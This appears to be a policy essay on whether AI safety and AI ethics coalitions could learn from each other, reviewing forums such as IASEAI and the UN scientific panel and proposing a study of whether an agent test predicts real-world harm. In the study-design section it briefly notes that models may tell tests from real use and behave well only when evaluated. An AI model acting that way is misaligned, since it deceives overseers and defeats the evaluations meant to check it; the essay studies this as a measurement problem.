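Whether the coalitions need to learn depends on whether the fact they dispute would change what either side supports. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned person puts it at 20%. They are considering two measures, each of which costs 10 units of value. Either measure would save 200 units if a catastrophe were otherwise going to happen. Public reports of AI incidents would also prevent present harms worth 15 units, while licences for the largest models would not. The net value of each measure is:

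*present benefit* + (200 × *chance of catastrophe*) − *cost*

| Measure | Net value to the sceptic | Net value to the concerned person |
|---|---|---|
| Public incident reports | +5.2 | +45 |
| Licences for the largest models | −9.8 | +30 |

Both coalitions should support incident reports, so they gain little by arguing about catastrophe first. Similarly, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* jointly endorsed outside audits while still disagreeing about when strong AGI might arrive.

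The licences are worth having only if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%, and the two people disagree about whether it is. The concerned person might still win the sceptic's support by backing something else that the sceptic values at more than 9.8 units. But trading votes would pass the law without settling who is right about the risk. If the sceptic is right, the licences will be a waste, and if the concerned person is right, the sceptic's resistance could do great harm.

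Even the easy bargain depends on both sides being right that incident reports would prevent 15 units of present harm. If companies hid most incidents and the true figure were 5, the sceptic would be supporting a measure that did more harm than good by their own standards. Allies have little reason to question a shared belief. Both sides in Prince William Sound similarly shared the false belief that groundings were the most likely tanker accident.

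The September letter leaves a problem of this kind unresolved. Its signatories want independent evaluations of advanced AI, but a regulator would have to choose the tests. If it could fund ten evaluations a year, the coalitions might agree to split them equally between dangerous capabilities and discrimination, but a compromise could not settle whether a test works. A test that exaggerates what models can do might suit safety groups that want stricter rules, and ethics groups might accept it because they would rather have some evaluations than none. The regulator would then be enforcing the law with bad measurements that both coalitions had a political reason not to challenge.

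Some bargains can produce evidence that the rival sides lack. Colorado's companies and their critics never agreed on whether fracking endangered groundwater, but because of the rule, scientists knew which chemicals to look for in wells. A law on incident reports or independent evaluations could produce similar evidence about AI if it required regulators to publish the results and methods. The coalitions could write that requirement into a bill even if each expects the results to prove the other wrong.

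## What kind of forum would suit the AI disputes, and what could defeat it?

If a law made companies publish their evaluations of AI models, both coalitions would have more evidence, but they would still need somewhere to argue about what it means. Several forums already bring AI safety and AI ethics researchers together. Research on other disputes suggests asking whether both coalitions help choose the questions these forums discuss, whether members have to answer each other's objections, and whether anyone checks what members believed before and after.

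### The forums that already exist

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) holds an annual conference in Paris. The first, in February 2025, was by invitation, and people applied with a statement of interest or a proposed talk, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second, in February 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both prominent in AI safety. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel there with speakers from human rights and digital policy organisations.

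Both coalitions therefore attend, but they can do so without debating each other, and Roytburg and Miller call the gap between the two fields a defining challenge for IASEAI. One 2026 workshop came closer to a shared inquiry. DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* reports that the workshop brought several disciplines together to ask how human oversight of AI differs from other kinds of human involvement, and what makes oversight effective. The 2025 conference ended with a ten-point call to action, according to Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), but we can't tell from a joint statement whether anyone changed their mind.

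The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments a review of research on general-purpose AI. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. Sayash Kapoor and Atoosa Kasirzadeh helped write the 2026 edition, and its senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan and Stuart Russell. Critics of the 2023 pause letter therefore worked on the same text as people who fear losing control of AI.

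The British government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report* (2024) says the report should explain where and why experts disagree, and can note dissenting views if contributors fail to reach a consensus. But the writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has the final responsibility. A disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, so readers can infer little about what people believe from seeing them listed as contributors.

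The 2026 edition is also less useful to the ethics coalition than the 2025 edition, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The writers dropped these subjects to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, and left the broader ones to other assessments, such as the UN scientific panel's. They kept sexual deepfakes and effects on work, but someone who wanted to argue about discrimination would have to do so elsewhere.

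The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed (Euronews, 2026). Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who wrote a book on AI ethics, and Sonia Livingstone, an expert on children's rights, alongside employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

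The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) mostly presents a "broad consensus" and notes that nobody has to endorse every point. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that this obscures disagreements that readers need to see. They want the panel to say what counts as consensus and how it treats minority views. Dignum did not oppose the panel from the start, having served on the UN body that recommended creating it.

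Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel puts catastrophic risk ahead of the harms of existing systems. This complaint is less convincing, because most of the panel's eight main findings concern issues such as unequal access to AI, human rights and the concentration of AI development in a few companies. But they are right that the panel does not explain how it ranked its topics, which makes the suspicion hard to dispel.

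The Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety was smaller and narrower in subject. Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 people to San Francisco for a day in November 2024. Twelve of them had spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background paper, and a professional facilitator took part. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* lists participants from the AI Now Institute, Google DeepMind, Meta and Hugging Face, as well as David Krueger, an academic known for his concern about catastrophic risk.

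This was good preparation for a technical discussion, but the organisers had already taken a position on openness. They had coordinated a 2023 letter that called openness "an antidote not a poison", and they asked participants for approaches to safety that reflected its values. A participant who thought developers should withhold powerful models could help choose safety tools, but could not easily reopen the question of release. The proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), conclude that openness can make AI safer, which many participants probably believed when they arrived.

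None of these forums appears to have recorded what participants believed before and after, so although some people may have learned a great deal from their opponents, nobody can show it. The forums also didn't have rivals make different predictions and then run a study together to test them.

### A design for one question

The following design, which nobody has tried, illustrates how a forum could examine whether a test of AI agents predicts the harm they do in use. Participants at the Columbia Convening discussed agents that choose a babysitter or book a holiday, and that might leak private information or misspend money. Suppose a regulator is considering a test that puts an agent in a simulated office and counts how often it exceeds its instructions. An agent passes if it rarely does so. The regulator wants to know whether agents that pass do less harm in real offices than agents that fail.

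The two coalitions might well expect different answers. A safety researcher might think that an agent's tendencies matter most, so agents that fail the test will do far more harm than agents that pass. An ethics researcher might think that harm depends mainly on how an organisation uses the agent, including whether its staff have the time and authority to stop it. There is also a real chance that the test is useless. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so an agent might behave well only in the simulation.

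The regulator would convene the study, because it has to decide whether to require the test, and would promise in writing to respond to the findings. It would hire a facilitator acceptable to both sides. Each coalition would nominate twelve people, and a lottery would choose six from each. Before the lottery, the facilitator would ask all 24 nominees to predict the result. If they all expected the same result, the panel would have no disagreement to investigate, so the facilitator would ask for other nominees. AI companies would answer questions but have no vote.

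The twelve members would then agree on the methods before anyone collected data. They would have to define a harmful action, such as sending a customer's records to the wrong person or spending money without permission. Two reviewers who did not know which agent was involved would judge each case. The members would also compare offices where staff approve an agent's risky actions with offices where it acts alone. Careful organisations are more likely to require approval, so the researchers would assign the requirement at random within each organisation, and only for tasks whose mistakes staff could reverse. Ethics researchers could add a question about who suffers the harm, so that each coalition had its own question to test.

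Finally, each member would write down what results they expected and what would change their mind about requiring the test. Here is one possible set of results, with invented numbers:

| Harmful actions per 10,000 tasks | Staff approve risky actions | Agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that passed the test | 2 | 10 |
| Agents that failed the test | 4 | 20 |

Agents that failed the test did twice as much harm as those that passed, so the test does predict harm. But acting without approval multiplied the harm by five, so an agent that passed and acted alone did more harm than one that failed and needed approval. Ethics researchers who had dismissed the test would have to admit that it has some value, and safety researchers who had wanted to rely on it that a rule requiring approval might prevent more harm.

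The study would need to be large. With 10,000 tasks in each group, 2 harmful actions in one and 4 in the other could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 tasks, the same rates would give 20 and 40, and a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The researchers would also need several agents in each row, because a single bad product could otherwise produce the whole difference.

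Even a study of this size would reveal little about catastrophes. If reviewers found no extremely severe event in 100,000 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000. At a billion tasks a year, that rate would mean 30,000 such events. The members should therefore agree beforehand that the study covers only ordinary harm, to reduce the risk that someone cites it as proof that the agents are safe.

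The regulator would need each company to keep the same version of its agent running during the study and to hand over records of what it did. An independent auditor would choose which tasks to examine, so that companies could not pick flattering ones. Companies could ask the auditor to remove trade secrets but could not block publication. One technical expert from each coalition would see the original records, while the public would get the methods, code and anonymous counts. This would not satisfy everyone, judging by the arguments over confidential data in Prince William Sound and the Six Cities Study.

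Governments, companies and foundations would pay into a common fund before anyone chose the question. The fund would pay for members' time and for the two technical experts. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled contributions for the UN panel, so that no government's support is tied to particular results. They also want the panel to publish how much each donor gives and each member's interests, which would be sensible here too.

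The panel would publish its findings on a fixed date, whether or not its members agreed, and leave recommendations for later. In the same document, dissenting members would say which step they rejected, such as the definition of harm or the choice of offices, and what further evidence would persuade them. Critics could then look for that evidence instead of guessing what the argument was about.

All 24 nominees would answer a private questionnaire before the study, when the results came out and a year later. It would ask them to estimate how much more harm failing agents do and to predict the other side's answers. The twelve people who lost the lottery would only read the results. If members revised their estimates more than these readers did, the meetings probably helped. If both groups revised them equally, the evidence was probably enough on its own. Twelve people in each group are too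 few for a firm conclusion, so organisers would have to combine answers from several such studies.

### Is the conflict already too bitter?

The ACF's conflict hypothesis predicts little learning when rivals feel seriously threatened. The legislative fights of 2026 suggest that conflict between the organisations is moderate. At least one safety group opposed the draft Great American AI Act partly on civil rights grounds, and safety and consumer groups later wrote to the Senate together.

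Conflict between some prominent individuals looks much worse. Timnit Gebru argues that talk of existential risk has helped companies capture their regulators, and people who agree with her may see a joint study as part of the problem. Public letters also make relations look friendlier than they are, because they list only the people who were willing to sign.

Organisers could ask nominees how threatening they find the other side's proposals, which would be better evidence of hostility than letters and bills. If the nominees were very hostile, organisers could start with people who design and audit tests, who have less of a public position to defend. Organisers could also choose a test that no pending bill mentions, but the result would matter less and lawmakers might ignore it.

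### Would companies hand over the evidence?

Companies control most of what the study needs. The UN panel reports that most countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. It also warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own products. But Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel itself relies heavily on developers' evidence. If experts appointed by the General Assembly could not avoid relying on that evidence, a small forum would probably find it harder.

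A regulator with the legal power to demand records could overcome much of the problem. Without such a regulator, the researchers could ask organisations that use agents for any records they keep of what went wrong, though contracts might stop the organisations from sharing them. The researchers could also run open-weight agents themselves, which would give them full control, but the results might not apply to the closed products that most offices use.

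Governments can also disrupt a study. Tucker and colleagues describe how an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. A study that depended on one company's agent would have lost access to it, which is another reason to include agents from several companies.

### Would the two sides be equal?

Equal numbers of seats would not give the coalitions equal influence if one had far more staff to check the analysis. Members would also need time to take part. The UN panel held more than 60 online meetings in about three months, or nearly five a week. A university or a large company can spare someone for that, but a campaign group with four employees may not be able to.

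Paying members and giving each coalition its own expert would reduce the inequality between small and well-funded groups. A shorter study would also help, since people without a large organisation behind them drop out first when there are many meetings. But none of these measures would give a small group as much influence outside the forum as a well-funded one, which could still hire people to promote its interpretation of the results.

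### Would taking part legitimise the wrong question?

Some ethics researchers may refuse to take part because they fear lending credibility to somebody else's view of the problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people can use the other community's concerns as "rhetorical cover" while leaving their own methods and priorities unchanged. A company might advertise that ethics researchers had helped to check its agent, even if they had criticised it. Organisers can also remove the subjects that some participants care about most, as the narrower scope of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* shows.

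The design gives ethics researchers some protection, because they would help write the question and could publish a dissent. The rules could also forbid companies from using members' names in advertising, and let anyone resign with a public explanation. But these measures don't resolve the objection that an agent should never decide welfare claims, however well it performs. Studying whether a test predicts harm could suggest that a good enough score would make the agent acceptable.

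A critic who thinks no one should use the agent may be right to stay off the panel and campaign against the agent instead. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that confrontation can be valuable when it reveals whose evidence people treat as authoritative. The organisers might persuade other critics to join by stating that a valid test does not settle whether anyone should use the agent. If the ethics coalition's strongest critics still refuse, the organisers should not describe the panel as representing the whole coalition.

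Safety researchers could similarly worry that if the forum studied only everyday mistakes, officials might conclude that these were the main danger. Letting the coalitions take turns proposing questions would be fairer than trying to find a single question that reflects both sets of priorities equally.

### Would it depend on too few people?

The same people appear repeatedly in the existing forums. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, helps lead the UN panel and spoke at IASEAI. Kapoor helped prepare the Columbia Convening and write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. He also worked on the article that set out common ground with the *AI 2027* team. People known to both sides can make introductions and explain unfamiliar arguments, but a forum that relied on them could collapse if one of them lost interest or fell out with a coalition.

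Well-known members can also make a forum look less neutral. Tucker and colleagues say that the UN panel's emphasis on advanced AI mirrors the research of some of its most prominent members, though they do not question those members' integrity. Choosing members by lottery would bring in new people, and publishing the whole procedure would let others repeat the study without the original organisers. But unknown members may have less influence over their colleagues, and many more people would notice if a famous critic changed their mind.

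### Would the results arrive too late?

Scientific panels have to trade speed against scrutiny. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over each assessment, which leaves time for extensive review. The UN's AI panel reports every year and can issue briefs in between, but the briefs receive less scrutiny. Even a yearly report can be too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl say they published an early update to their 2025 report because the field was moving too fast. A second update followed in November 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

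The proposed study has some protection against this because it evaluates a test, which could remain useful after the agents it was first used on are replaced. But the test would stop predicting harm if newer agents were better at recognising the simulation, or if developers trained them to pass, and either may happen. The panel could agree in advance to repeat the comparison on each new generation of agents and to withdraw its finding if the test failed. Repeating agreed methods should be much quicker than negotiating them. But if agents changed so much that the members had to redefine harm every time, the forum would never catch up.

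### Does location matter?

Political institutions affect how often opponents work together. In a majoritarian democracy, one party can often govern alone, so a coalition can succeed by winning over that party. In a consensus democracy, several parties usually share power, and major changes need broad agreement. *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies* (Satoh, Gronow and colleagues, 2025) examined whether organisations in consensus democracies work more often with partners who disagree with them. It used surveys of 551 organisations involved in climate policy in nine countries, from the same research project as Karimo and colleagues' study.

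For each organisation, they calculated how far its partners' answers were from its own on the ten most divisive statements in its country. Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For one statement, the difference is:

*difference* = √(average of (*partner's answer* − *own answer*)²)

If an organisation answered 5 and its three partners answered 5, 4 and 2, the squared gaps would be 0, 1 and 9. Their average is 3.33, and its square root is about 1.8. Satoh and colleagues then averaged the result over the ten statements and compared it with a standard score for each country's institutions, which is higher in consensus democracies. Six of the countries show how mixed the pattern is:

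| Country | Institutional score | Average difference from partners | Average number of partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1.48 | 1.15 | 18.0 |
| Sweden | 0.87 | 0.91 | 5.5 |
| Japan | 0.71 | 0.77 | 7.4 |
| India | 0.63 | 1.27 | 7.9 |
| Australia | −0.65 | 0.84 | 4.9 |
| South Korea | −1.29 | 0.78 | 7.2 |

Overall, organisations in consensus democracies had more partners and disagreed with them more. The pattern remained when Satoh and colleagues left out any single country, but it was weaker without Finland or South Korea. Japan was an exception, possibly because it was surveyed a year after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, when energy policy was unusually contentious. With only nine countries, it is hard to be sure that institutions caused the difference.

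This evidence is about cooperation rather than learning. Organisations may work with opponents whose votes they need without believing anything new. Satoh and colleagues suggest that cooperation in consensus democracies may be shallower. They also warn that powerful organisations can use cooperation to force weaker ones to submit, and some ethics researchers fear something similar. The United States was not in the sample, and its federal system does not fit neatly into either type.

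Moving the meetings would probably not be enough, because American researchers who fly to Paris for IASEAI still return to the same funders, legislators and rivals. If institutions matter, it is probably because they determine whose agreement a coalition needs to change the law. A regulator in Finland might therefore find local groups more willing to take part than a regulator in Australia would, but the Finnish regulator might have less power over American AI companies. Running the same study in both countries, with the same questionnaire before and after, would show whether participants in Finland also changed their minds more often.
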